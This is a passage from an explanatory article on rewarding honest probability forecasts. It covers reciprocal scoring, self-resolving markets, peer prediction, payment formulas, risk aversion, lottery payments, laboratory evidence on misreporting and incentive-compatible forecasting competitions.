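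Reciprocal scoring did significantly worse (−0.51 against −0.61) on a secondary measure that used all five percentiles each participant gave. That result is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distance from each percentile to the actual outcome, so someone who gives the same number for all five can beat someone who honestly gives a wide range.

Lehmann identifies a more serious limitation, which is that the participants were predicting a panel of experts rather than each other. The experts were themselves competing on actual outcomes, and the participants may well have assumed that the panel would be closer to the truth than they were. The experiment shows that ordinary people work about as hard to match a trusted panel as to match reality, but not what two teams would do if each were the other's only reference.

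In a second study, in August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters and asked them to predict US deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and under 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams could not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. But both teams could read the same published models and news, so they might have agreed even if those sources were wrong.

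The forecasts that could be checked were too low, which shows that two teams can agree closely and both be far from the truth. The median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000, close to the forecasters' 75th percentile. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, and the total had reached nearly 317,000 by late September.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. The organisers had chosen these experienced forecasters for their good records, so a less select group might have misreported their beliefs more often.

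In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging which questions and explanations are most useful. On such topics, the organiser could not check judgments against actual outcomes, which is how the errors in the COVID-19 forecasts were found.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan and colleagues let each forecaster see all the earlier reports, and make it hard for any one forecaster to mislead the reference. Their design is a prediction market, in which participants take turns to revise a shared forecast and earn money for improving it. It runs as follows:

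1. The organiser publishes a starting probability.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with their own evidence, and reports a new probability.
3. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
4. The last report becomes the reference, r.
5. The last k forecasters, including the one who set the reference, get a flat fee. Everyone else earns their score against r minus the previous forecaster's score against r. This is a market scoring rule with a forecast in place of the outcome.

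Suppose the market stands at 0.5, a forecaster moves it to 0.6, and the final report is 0.8. The forecaster earns

0.8 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.101 nats.

The last forecaster, whose report is the reference, has seen every earlier report, so an honest forecaster expects the reference to equal their own belief on average. Distorting the reference with a false report is difficult because at least k later forecasters will add their own evidence, which gradually outweighs the false report. Forecasters who report too near the end for this to work get the flat fee.

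The number of later forecasters needed, k, depends on the quality of the evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far a misreport can move the expected reference away from the forecaster's belief. If each forecaster's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, the limit is 0.94 × 0.8ᵏ, which falls below one percentage point with 21 later forecasters. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, it takes 149. Fewer may be enough, since these are worst-case figures, but the method clearly needs many forecasters.

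The organiser also has to choose how quickly the market closes. With k = 21 and a target of 30 scored forecasters, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula gives a closing probability of 1/51 after each report. The market then has 51 forecasters on average, and each has about a 34% chance of getting only the flat fee.

Honesty is an equilibrium under five assumptions:

- Forecasters care only about expected payment and update their beliefs perfectly, and everyone knows this.
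- They start from the same beliefs about the question and about what evidence others might have.
- Different evidence always leads to a different belief, so that later forecasters can work out from a report what its author knew.
- Once the answer is fixed, one forecaster's evidence tells you nothing more about another's.
- No forecaster's evidence is close to worthless or close to conclusive.

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to satisfy. If twenty forecasters have all read the same flawed study, the last one may treat their reports as twenty independent pieces of evidence for its conclusion. A self-resolving market would pay them for this mistake, which a market that pays on the real outcome would eventually penalise.

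The theory also assumes that gathering evidence takes no effort. Each new piece of evidence usually adds less than the one before, so late forecasters have the least to gain from research, yet everyone's pay depends on the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the question of effort to later work.

Besides honest reporting, there is an equilibrium in which forecasters all repeat the same number whatever they believe. None of them then improves on the previous report, so everyone on scored pay earns zero except possibly the first, who can profit from moving the market to the agreed number. This equilibrium is therefore less attractive than honesty, but still possible. In a variant of the design, each forecaster's reference is the report a fixed even number of places later. Forecasters could then earn unlimited sums by alternating between 0 and 1, since each would contradict the last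 report and match their own reference. This is one reason to prefer a single final reference.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Peer prediction methods reward a report by comparing it with other people's reports. Under these methods, honesty is usually a forecaster's best strategy only if the others are honest too, whereas with real outcomes it is best whatever anyone else does.

Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate the danger of paying experts to agree by asking which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so an expert paid for agreeing with others should say Florida too. Paying for agreement can also discourage work, as their model of essay grading shows. Graders who read carefully judge an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time, while those who take a quick look judge whether the writing is good correctly 90% of the time. Two graders who both judge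 quality agree in 58% of cases, and two who judge only the writing agree in 82%, so graders earn more by making the easier, less useful judgement.

One remedy is to reward agreement only when it is specific to the question. In *Water from Two Rocks*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) give two forecasters several similar questions. They reward the pair for agreeing on the same question and subtract an amount that depends on how well one person's forecast matches the other's forecast for a different question. Two people who always say 100% agree equally well in both comparisons, so they gain little. The payment estimates the mutual information between the two sets of forecasts. It can be made immediately, but it requires a batch of similar questions and two forecasters whose evidence is independent given the outcome. It also can't distinguish honest forecasters from a pair who both swap "yes" and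 "no" throughout.

People do find these dishonest equilibria. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game over many rounds. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones, while workers on a fixed fee were more honest. The game made coordination unusually easy, since it was repeated and displayed the possible earnings. It also favoured the fixed fee, because telling the truth took no effort. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding agreement can make reports less honest than paying a fixed fee.

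Tests on forecasts have given mixed results. Lehmann reports that in a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues, scoring people against a combination of other forecasts made them more accurate about unlikely events than people who weren't scored, and about as accurate as people scored with the Brier score. In Court and colleagues' 2018 study of Australian box office takings, people earned more the closer they were to the median guess, and they did better than chance. They were much more accurate on other questions that were scored on actual takings, but those questions may have been easier.

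A 2020 study by Mandal and colleagues aimed to test peer prediction for long-term forecasting. Lehmann finds it unconvincing because every group forecast worse than random guessing and the study had little to do with long-term questions. The researchers also compared participants with averages from an earlier tournament that had paid for accuracy, so participants were not really playing against each other.

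Another difficulty is that people may respond to what researchers tell them about a payment scheme instead of the scheme itself. The Bayesian Truth Serum is a well-known peer prediction method that also asks people to predict the distribution of others' answers. Most experiments on it simply told participants that honesty would earn them the most. In one, people making hypothetical donations said they would give 77% of their earnings, while people making real donations gave 44%. Hypothetical donors who were told that honesty paid said 47%. The assurance worked, but Lehmann warns that it can be untrue, since honesty maximises the reward only if other people are honest and the theory's assumptions hold.

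Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend any of these methods for science, policy or business. Srinivasan and colleagues support their market with theory alone and call experiments the most important next step. Lehmann also advises against peer prediction whenever the truth will become known. For the five-year question about the rail link, the organisation should therefore wait for the council's decision and pay on a fixed date.

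## Turning scores into payment

When the payment date arrives, the organisation has to turn a log score, which is never above zero, into an amount of money that a forecaster will accept. The simplest formula is

payment = base + rate × log score,

where the base is a fixed sum and the rate is a number of dollars per nat. Neither a fixed sum nor a positive multiplier changes which report has the highest expected payment, so the organisation can set both to suit its budget.

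### Setting the base and the rate

Suppose the rate is $100 per nat and the organisation limits reports to the range 0.001 to 0.999. The worst log score is then −6.908, which takes $690.78 off the base, so a forecaster with a base of $691 never owes money. A forecaster who reports 0.7 receives $655 if the project finishes on time and $571 if it is late.

Most of that money is in effect a flat fee. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it expects $630, while one who ignores the question and reports 0.5 gets $622 whatever the outcome. The difference is about $8, so the organisation spends over $600 to create a small incentive.

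| Accepted reports | Worst log score | Base needed at $100 per nat | Rate a $691 base can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.9999 | −9.210 | $922 | $75 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | −6.908 | $691 | $100 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | −4.605 | $461 | $150 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | −2.996 | $300 | $231 |

A narrower range allows a stronger incentive for the same money, but forecasters with more extreme beliefs can then report only the nearest limit.

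An organisation might try to save money by keeping the wide range of allowed reports, offering a base of $300 and cancelling any debt. The payment then stops falling once the forecaster has given the actual outcome less than about a 5% chance, which has the same effect as flooring the score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 expects $267.49 from reporting 0.9 and $269.91 from reporting 0.999. Clipping reports to between 0.05 and 0.95 would fit the same $300 budget without rewarding exaggeration.

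### What a misreport costs

At $100 per nat, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 loses $0.64 on average by reporting 0.75 and $15.37 by reporting 0.9. If the forecaster would gain more than that elsewhere by misreporting, the payment is too small to make honesty the better choice. For example, if a consultant with the same belief would get $50 of extra work by pleasing the project manager with a report of 0.9, honest reporting earns more only when the rate is above $325 per nat.

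Some outside gains grow steadily with the report. Suppose each extra percentage point of optimism is worth $1 to the forecaster. The slope of the expected payoff is then

rate × (p − q)/(q(1 − q)) + 100,

and the best report is the one that makes it zero. For a belief of 0.7, that report is 0.837 at $100 per nat, 0.720 at $1,000 and 0.702 at $10,000. The error shrinks as the rate rises but never quite disappears. The expected score is flat at the honest report, so the first small step away costs almost nothing, while the outside gain starts at once. Paying $10,000 per nat would also require a base of about $69,000 to rule out debts.

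### Risk aversion

High rates cause another problem by making the forecaster's pay vary more. A risk-averse forecaster will shift the reported probability towards one half, accepting a slightly lower average payment to narrow the gap between the higher and lower payments.

A common model of risk aversion is exponential utility, which values a payment of x dollars at −exp(−x/T), where T is the person's risk tolerance in dollars. Someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000 would just about accept an even chance of winning $10,000 or losing $5,000.

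Write c for the rate divided by T. The base multiplies every value by the same positive number, so it drops out. A score of ln q is then worth −exp(−c ln q), which equals −q^(−c), and the forecaster wants to maximise

−p q^(−c) − (1 − p)(1 − q)^(−c).

Setting the slope to zero gives p/q^(1+c) = (1 − p)/(1 − q)^(1+c), and therefore

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(1+c)).

At c = 1, the forecaster reports the square root of their odds. A belief of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so they report odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75. With more than two outcomes, the report for each outcome is proportional to p^(1/(1+c)), where p is the forecaster's belief in that outcome. At c = 1, a forecaster with beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 reports 0.523, 0.279 and 0.198, which nearly doubles the smallest probability.

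The table gives the best reports of a forecaster with a risk tolerance of $10,000.

| Belief | $100 per nat (c = 0.01) | $1,000 per nat (c = 0.1) | $10,000 per nat (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.698 | 0.684 | 0.604 |
| 0.90 | 0.898 | 0.881 | 0.750 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.909 |

The same formula covers people who enjoy risk, for whom c is negative. At c = −1, a score of ln q is worth exp(ln q) = q to the forecaster, so the log score acts like the proportional payment and the best report is 0 or 1.

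Bickel calculated the largest possible distortion for a range of stakes and concluded that it is usually small. To keep every report within 0.03 of the forecaster's belief, the payment per nat should stay below about 14% of the forecaster's risk tolerance when there are two outcomes, and about 7.5% when there are four. For a risk tolerance of $10,000, those limits are about $1,400 and $750 per nat. Bickel thinks few real assessments would involve such sums.

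Although its penalty is unlimited, the log score also distorts reports less than the quadratic and spherical scores for most beliefs, when all three are scaled to give the same reward for certainty in the right answer and the same reward for a uniform forecast. On a yes-or-no question with this scaling, the gap between the scores for being right and being wrong is smaller under the log score than under the quadratic score as long as the probability reported for the likelier answer is below 0.904. The quadratic and spherical scores distort reports less for beliefs near 0 and 1, which matters to an organisation buying insurance against a rare delay.

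A higher rate therefore reduces the effect of outside gains but increases the effect of risk aversion. At $10,000 per nat, an outside gain of $1 per percentage point raises the report of a forecaster who believes 0.7 to only 0.702, but risk aversion lowers it to 0.604. Healy and Kagel, economists at Ohio State University, attribute two remedies for risk aversion to Savage: paying small amounts and paying in chances of winning a prize. Small payments leave forecasters open to outside gains.

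### Forecasters with a stake in the event

An employee may already be due a bonus if the project finishes on time. If they care only about average pay, the bonus doesn't change their best report, because it doesn't depend on what they report. A risk-averse employee has a reason to hedge by understating the chance of finishing on time, since this raises the scoring payment they get if they lose the bonus.

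Under exponential utility, a bonus of G dollars multiplies the on-time term by exp(−G/T), because an extra dollar matters less to someone who has just received the bonus. The best report then satisfies

q/(1 − q) = [exp(−G/T) × p/(1 − p)]^(1/(1+c)).

At a rate of $100 per nat, a forecaster with a risk tolerance of $10,000 and a $5,000 bonus for finishing on time would report a 0.585 chance of doing so if she believed it was 0.7. This pays $32 more than an honest report if the project is late and $18 less if it is on time. A supplier with the same belief and risk tolerance who would earn $5,000 from a delay would report 0.791.

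Lowering the rate does not help. As it approaches zero, the employee's best report approaches 0.586, because even a small payment is worth more in the outcome where they are poorer. Hedging is worth only about $3 to the employee in this example, so many people would not bother to work it out. But as with impatience, averaging the reports of everyone on the same bonus scheme would not remove the error. Asking someone without a stake is safer than estimating G and T.

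### Paying in lottery tickets

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) turns Savage's idea of paying in probabilities into a general method. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if their prediction error is smaller than an independent random number. Otherwise, they get a smaller prize or nothing.

For a yes-or-no question, the error can be the Brier score, and the random number can be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. A forecaster who reports 0.8 gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens, which gives a 96% chance of winning, and 0.64 if it does not, which gives a 36% chance. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.8, the overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. Reporting 0.7 instead would lower it to 83%.

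The forecaster can end up with only two amounts of money. If W is the overall chance of winning, their expected utility is

W × (utility of the prize) + (1 − W) × (utility of the smaller prize),

which rises in a straight line with W. Risk-averse and risk-loving people alike want the highest W. Since W is a fixed number plus a positive multiple of the expected score, the honest report maximises it. In theory the organisation can therefore offer a large prize without making risk-averse forecasters retreat towards one half.

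A probability of winning must lie between 0 and 1, so the method needs a score with a lowest and a highest value. The log score has no lowest value until the organisation clips reports. With a range of 0.001 to 0.999, it can set

chance of winning = 1 + (log score)/6.908.

A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 wins the log-score lottery 91.2% of the time by reporting 0.7, 90.0% by reporting 0.5 and 88.9% by reporting 0.9. In the lottery based on the Brier score, the same reports win 79%, 75% and 75% of the time. These misreports reduce the chance of winning more in the Brier lottery because the log lottery uses much of its range of winning chances for extreme mistakes.

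Lottery payment does not solve the hedging problem. The prize is still worth less to someone who has just received a $5,000 bonus, so the employee in the earlier example would report 0.586. Lottery payment also relies on people combining their uncertainty about the event with the odds of the lottery into one overall chance of winning.

In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel prefer a price list that does not need this last assumption. Each of its 100 rows offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and a lottery that pays $8 with a stated probability, from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The forecaster picks the row at which to switch from the event to the lottery, and one row, drawn at random, determines the payment. Anyone who switches too early or too late gets the option they like less on some rows. However, the price list's incentive near the honest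 report is half as strong as the Brier lottery's.

### Correcting reports afterwards

A third approach leaves the payment unchanged and corrects the reports. Offerman and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, measured people's biases by asking them to report probabilities they already knew. If someone reports 0.75 for a draw with a known probability of 0.9, the organisation can read a later report of 0.75 from that person as a belief of 0.9. Under exponential utility, one such answer determines c, which is enough to correct all of that person's reports.

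Real reports are less regular. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) estimated in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that participants who knew the incentives moved their reports about 29% of the way to one half when the true probability was 0.2 or 0.8, but 15% of the way when it was 0.3 or 0.7. A correction therefore needs test questions across the whole range of probabilities, with the same stakes as the real questions. Danz and colleagues point out that it also relies on people holding exact beliefs. A correction can't work for someone who reports 0.5 for every question.

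Healy and Kagel list a 2014 comparison by Harrison and colleagues. In it, reports made under the quadratic score and then corrected for risk aversion did about as well as reports rewarded by lottery, and better than uncorrected reports.

### What people do in the laboratory

Proper rules have generally done better than improper ones in experiments, and Danz and colleagues cite three works in support. One of them, Palfrey and Wang (2009), compared the log and quadratic rules with the proportional payment (the linear rule). Participants watched recorded play of a game and earned money for forecasting each next move. It is less clear whether paying people works better than simply asking them. Healy and Kagel list one study in which the quadratic rule did better than unpaid questions and another in which it made no difference.

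The first tests of lottery payment were encouraging. Hossain and Okui had each participant use both the lottery and the quadratic rule paid in money, and reports were more accurate under the lottery. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same when each participant used only one rule. As theory predicts, risk-averse participants distorted their reports under the quadratic rule. But Healy and Kagel say that paying in probabilities generally does not work in other kinds of experiment.

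Danz and colleagues then tested whether people were honest because of the lottery's incentives. In each of ten rounds, University of Pittsburgh students learned the chance that a computer had selected a red urn, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. Their first task was to report that chance, with an $8 prize at stake under the Brier lottery. About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. All heard that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but they got different amounts of detail about the payment.

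| What participants knew about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the assurance | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Assurance and a verbal description of the lottery | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Description, exact odds and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Description and exact odds | 41.5% | 52.8% |

A report counts as false here if it differs from the stated chance. Among students who saw the exact odds, 15% were truthful in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who had only the assurance. The false reports missed the stated chance by 17 percentage points on average, and they tended towards one half only when students saw the odds.

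In another version, students started with only the assurance and saw their chance of winning after each round. The share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. People can therefore learn to misreport from their own payments, even if nobody explains the formula.

A report of 0.5 is attractive because it wins 75% of the time whichever urn the computer selected, while an honest 0.8 wins either 96% or 36% of the time, depending on the urn. A report ten points away from the honest one lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. Several students said afterwards that they had chosen the steady 75%.

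Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose between pairs of lottery tickets, without mentioning beliefs. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 51% chose a pair that was closer to even than the pair with the best overall odds. When the chance was 30%, 38% did so. Measured risk attitudes did not predict who misreported, which suggests that the exponential formula describes only part of what people do, or perhaps a different group of people.

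The bias can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues replicated an experiment on competition, asking people to estimate their chance of coming first in a group of four. When participants received only the assurance, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. When participants saw the odds, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

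All these lotteries used the Brier score. A separate test of the quadratic rule, paid in money, gave a similar result: false reports rose from 25.6% to 39.2% when participants saw the incentives. None of the work described here makes the same comparison for the log score, although Bickel cites a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson in which it made little difference whether the log, quadratic or spherical score was used. Raising the payment rate had a larger effect, making people less confident in the outcome they thought most likely.

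### Replies to the Pittsburgh result

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards one half. Their reanalysis supports the statistics but adds no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new test using the odds of the UK National Lottery, with 140 people at a conference, but had only eight participants.

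Healy and Kagel did collect new data, and got a very different result. They paid people by the Brier lottery or the price list, or gave them only the assurance. When the chance of drawing red was 60%, 96.6% of individuals reported it correctly under the Brier lottery, 91.7% under the price list and 92.1% with only the assurance. For a coin flip, the figures were 84.8%, 91.5% and 93.7%.

Participants also worked in pairs, and Healy and Kagel read their chat messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. Eight of 61 pairs under the Brier lottery, and three of 61 under the price list, gave at least one answer that differed from a belief they had stated. Most errors came on hard questions, where people had to update a probability after seeing evidence. On the hardest of these, over 90% of pairs answered incorrectly under every payment scheme, and the chats showed more confusion than deliberate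 misreporting.

However, high accuracy on easy questions is weak evidence that the payment works. Healy and Kagel also tried a linear lottery, under which the best report for a 60% chance is 100%. They did not tell participants this, but 89.8% of individuals and all 30 pairs reported 60%. These participants may dislike lying, or may not have studied the odds. Bessler's experienced subjects learned to exploit an improper rule, so an organisation that hires the same forecasters for years should not count on a reluctance to lie.

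Healy and Kagel suspect that the on-screen interface explains much of the difference between the two laboratories' results. The Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider and watched the odds change, whereas Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number. The two groups also came from different populations and saw the question illustrated differently. Healy and Kagel ask people not to say that the Pittsburgh paper fails to replicate.

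### How much to tell forecasters

If detail about the payment makes people less honest, the organisation could give the assurance and withhold the formula. Only one of the 60 Pittsburgh students given just the assurance asked to see the payment rule. But Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this, because an incentive is meant to make people want to tell the truth. A professional forecaster who depends on the money will also want to check the formula, and may work it out from a few payments anyway.

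The assurance must also be true. If the organisation pays the log score in money and the forecaster gains nothing elsewhere from the report, it can truthfully say, "An honest report gives you the highest average payment." Saying "An honest report is best for you" may be false for someone who is risk-averse or has a bonus at stake. If the organisation pays by lottery, it can promise that an honest report gives the best chance of winning, whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk.

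Describing the lottery in words did little harm in Pittsburgh. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the payment in the instructions but leaving the figures off the screen where people enter their answers. An organisation could sensibly make the same compromise by publishing the full formula with worked examples, saying in one sentence what an honest forecast maximises, and asking for the probability on a page that shows no dollar amounts.

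Online studies may not need the formula. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a study in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared paid methods with simple unpaid questions and found that the theoretical advantages of payment did not always produce better data. However, their participants had no reason to distort their answers, whereas a consultant hoping for more work does.

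Danz and colleagues suggest asking for a less precise forecast in return for a stronger incentive. Suppose the organisation will buy cover only if the chance of an on-time finish is below 0.8. It can offer the forecaster a choice between $100 if the project finishes on time and a ticket with an 80% chance of $100. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 loses $10 on average by choosing the project over the ticket. Under the log formula with its $691 base, they would lose only $2.82 on average by reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7. The organisation learns only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below 0.8, but that is all it needs to decide whether to buy cover.

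## Scoring several forecasters against each other

If the organisation asked twenty forecasters about its project and gave each of them the $691 base from the earlier payment formula, it could spend up to $13,820. A single prize for the best score would cost less. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) say that one large prize also attracts more publicity than many small payments, and that payment by proper score is rare outside laboratories, while contests are common. But the proofs that honest forecasting is the best strategy assume that a forecaster wants the highest expected score, whereas contestants want to beat each other.

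### A prize for the top score

Suppose two forecasters both believe the project has a 0.7 chance of finishing on time, and the first reports 0.7. If the second also reports 0.7, they tie, and each has a 0.5 chance of the prize. Reporting 0.71 instead gives the second forecaster the better score whenever the project finishes on time, and so a 0.7 chance of winning. It lowers that forecaster's expected log score by only 0.0002 nats.

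The first forecaster could respond with 0.72, and so on. One of them can always gain by changing their report unless both already give the highest one the rules allow, so the organisation again collects yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities.

The prize can also go to someone other than the best forecaster. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice, the best forecaster, cannot win. If she reported 0 or 1 instead, she would win with probability 0.5.

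Many forecasters care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model this as a proper score plus a bonus for beating a rival. They find that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1 when the rival is honest. They also study the equilibrium when both forecasters are competitive. Even a tiny bonus can make exaggeration worthwhile. If the score pays $100 per nat, moving from 0.7 to 0.71 in the first example costs 2.4 cents on average and raises the chance of the bonus by 20 percentage points, so the move is profitable if the bonus is more than 12 cents.

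Exaggeration makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who knows how the forecasters exaggerate can correct for it. The correction works only while different beliefs lead to different reports, so it fails once everyone reports the maximum.

Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on college basketball run by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, described playing this way in an interview with the company. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

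### Contests with many questions

In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove that a forecaster who is far ahead gains by hedging, that is, by reporting something closer to what the others say, even when there are many questions. Contest organisers often assume that honesty becomes the best strategy once there are enough questions.

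In their example, one forecaster knows that each coin has a 0.9 chance of landing a particular way, and the others know nothing and report 0.5. Under the Brier score, the informed forecaster beats them by reporting 0.9 if more than 70% of the coins land the likelier way, or by reporting 0.7 if more than 60% do. With ten coins and one rival, the informed forecaster wins 95.9% of the time by honestly reporting 0.9 and 99.3% of the time by hedging to 0.7. Under the log score, the thresholds are 73% and 60%.

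As the number of coins grows, the distortion stays the same size, but the gain from it shrinks quickly. With 32 coins, an honest forecaster would lose only about 0.08% of the time. A forecaster might not bother to hedge for so small a gain, but one who does will report 0.7 while knowing the probability is 0.9.

Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will still be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes. Too many questions can weaken this honesty, because the better forecaster pulls ahead and the other no longer has a realistic chance of winning.

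### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. With one yes-or-no question and the rivals' reports fixed, a forecaster's report can lead to only four results: winning either way, winning only on a yes, winning only on a no, or never winning. Infinitely many reports are possible, so many of them must lead to the same result.

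Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better scores. Write Rᵢ for forecaster i's proper score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with higher scores better. With n forecasters, the Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism, or ELF, gives forecaster i the following chance of winning:

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average score of the others).

These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. The forecaster's report affects only Rᵢ, so reporting honestly maximizes the chance of winning by maximizing the expected score. As with the lottery payments described earlier, this holds whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would also give chances that add up to 1, but honest reporting would no longer maximize the chance of winning, because the total differs between outcomes.

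With several questions, ELF averages these chances, which is the same as picking one question at random and holding the lottery on that question alone. More accurate forecasters always have better odds, but with n entrants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants has at most a 2% chance of winning.

The second mechanism, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question, awards a point to the winner, and gives the prize to the forecaster with the most points. If the questions are independent, the probability of choosing the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. Forecasters do best by reporting honestly, provided they believe the questions are independent. A strike that could delay ten projects at once would violate that condition, though ELF would still reward honesty.

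I-ELF may need many questions. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster among n − 1 terrible ones. The perfect forecaster wins each point with probability 2/n, and each of the others wins it with probability just under 1/n, so a lucky rival can stay ahead for a long time. They show that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to n log n. A contest that picked the top score would need only about log n questions, provided the forecasts were honest.

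Their formulas give enough questions, though perhaps more than necessary. Suppose 100 people enter, and the organiser wants a 95% chance of choosing someone whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best. About 444,000 questions are enough for the lottery, compared with about 1,520 for the simple contest if entrants are honest. Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise for which the number of questions also grows with log n. Each forecaster's chance of winning changes smoothly with their total score, so reporting something far from their belief is a poor strategy, though small distortions may still improve their chance of winning.

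### Why the log score needs a limit

ELF, like the lottery payments, can use the log score only if the organisation clips reports. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no other formula avoids this problem under mild conditions. If a contest treats entrants alike, responds smoothly to their reports and makes honesty strictly best, it cannot always give a better chance of winning to the forecaster with the better expected score under an unbounded rule such as the log score.

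Suppose the organisation clips and scales the log score as it did for the lottery payments. If three forecasters report 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the project finishes on time, their chances of winning are 31.1%, 33.5% and 35.4%, all close to the one-in-three chance each would have in a random draw. Under the Brier score, their chances are 26.7%, 34.7% and 38.7%.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant contest that has used either of these lotteries, I-ELF or the compromise, and they think the randomness is an important reason. Their alternative uses no lottery and scores each contestant against a combination of the other contestants' forecasts, chosen after the event to fit the outcomes well. An expert who gave 6% to an event with a true probability of 5% would then lose little if the event happened, because the combined forecast might be 4%. On real forecasting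 data, these scores predicted contestants' later performance better than ordinary scores did. However, the proof about incentives covers an idealised contest scored against the true probabilities, not the method itself.

### Relative scores

The subtraction in ELF comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, a 2004 paper by Kilgour and Gerchak. Their rule pays each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster's report doesn't affect that average, so the honest report still has the highest expected payment, even if the forecaster expects the others to do well in one outcome and badly in the other.

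The Peer score on Metaculus applies this idea to the log score. If N people answer a question, and qᵢ is the probability that forecaster i gave to what happened, then

Peer scoreᵢ = 100 × [ln qᵢ − (1/(N − 1)) × Σ ln qⱼ],

where the sum covers everyone except i. Adding up all the Peer scores on a question gives zero, because each person's log score appears once with a plus sign and N − 1 times with a weight of −1/(N − 1). Because Metaculus clips reports, a Peer score on a yes-or-no question must lie between −691 and +691.

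The table shows the Peer scores and ELF chances for the three forecasters. The ELF chances use the Brier score.

| Report | ELF chance, on time | ELF chance, late | Peer score, on time | Peer score, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.7% | 46.7% | −46.2 | +106.0 |
| 0.7 | 34.7% | 34.7% | +4.3 | +29.4 |
| 0.9 | 38.7% | 18.7% | +42.0 | −135.4 |

Because the Peer scores add up to zero, an organisation can fix its total cost in advance. If it pays each of the three forecasters $691 plus $1 for every Peer point, it spends $2,073 whatever happens.

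Relative scores stop rewarding honesty if a forecaster can make the others do worse. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, someone opens extra accounts and enters bad forecasts from them, which raises the main account's relative score. Forecasters also have a reason to keep what they know to themselves. In 2021, nine of the top ten Metaculus forecasters commented on between 0.7% and 21% of the questions they answered, and the other commented on 60%. One top-ten forecaster said they had commented less over time after realising that sharing was against their interest.

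Forecasters could also gain by spreading false information. On PredictIt, a political betting site, the price of a contract on a US senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 after an unknown firm published an apparently fake poll. Sempere and Lawsen did not think this was an urgent problem for forecasting sites in 2021, but they expected it to get worse as prizes grew.

### Leaderboards, prizes and the choice of questions

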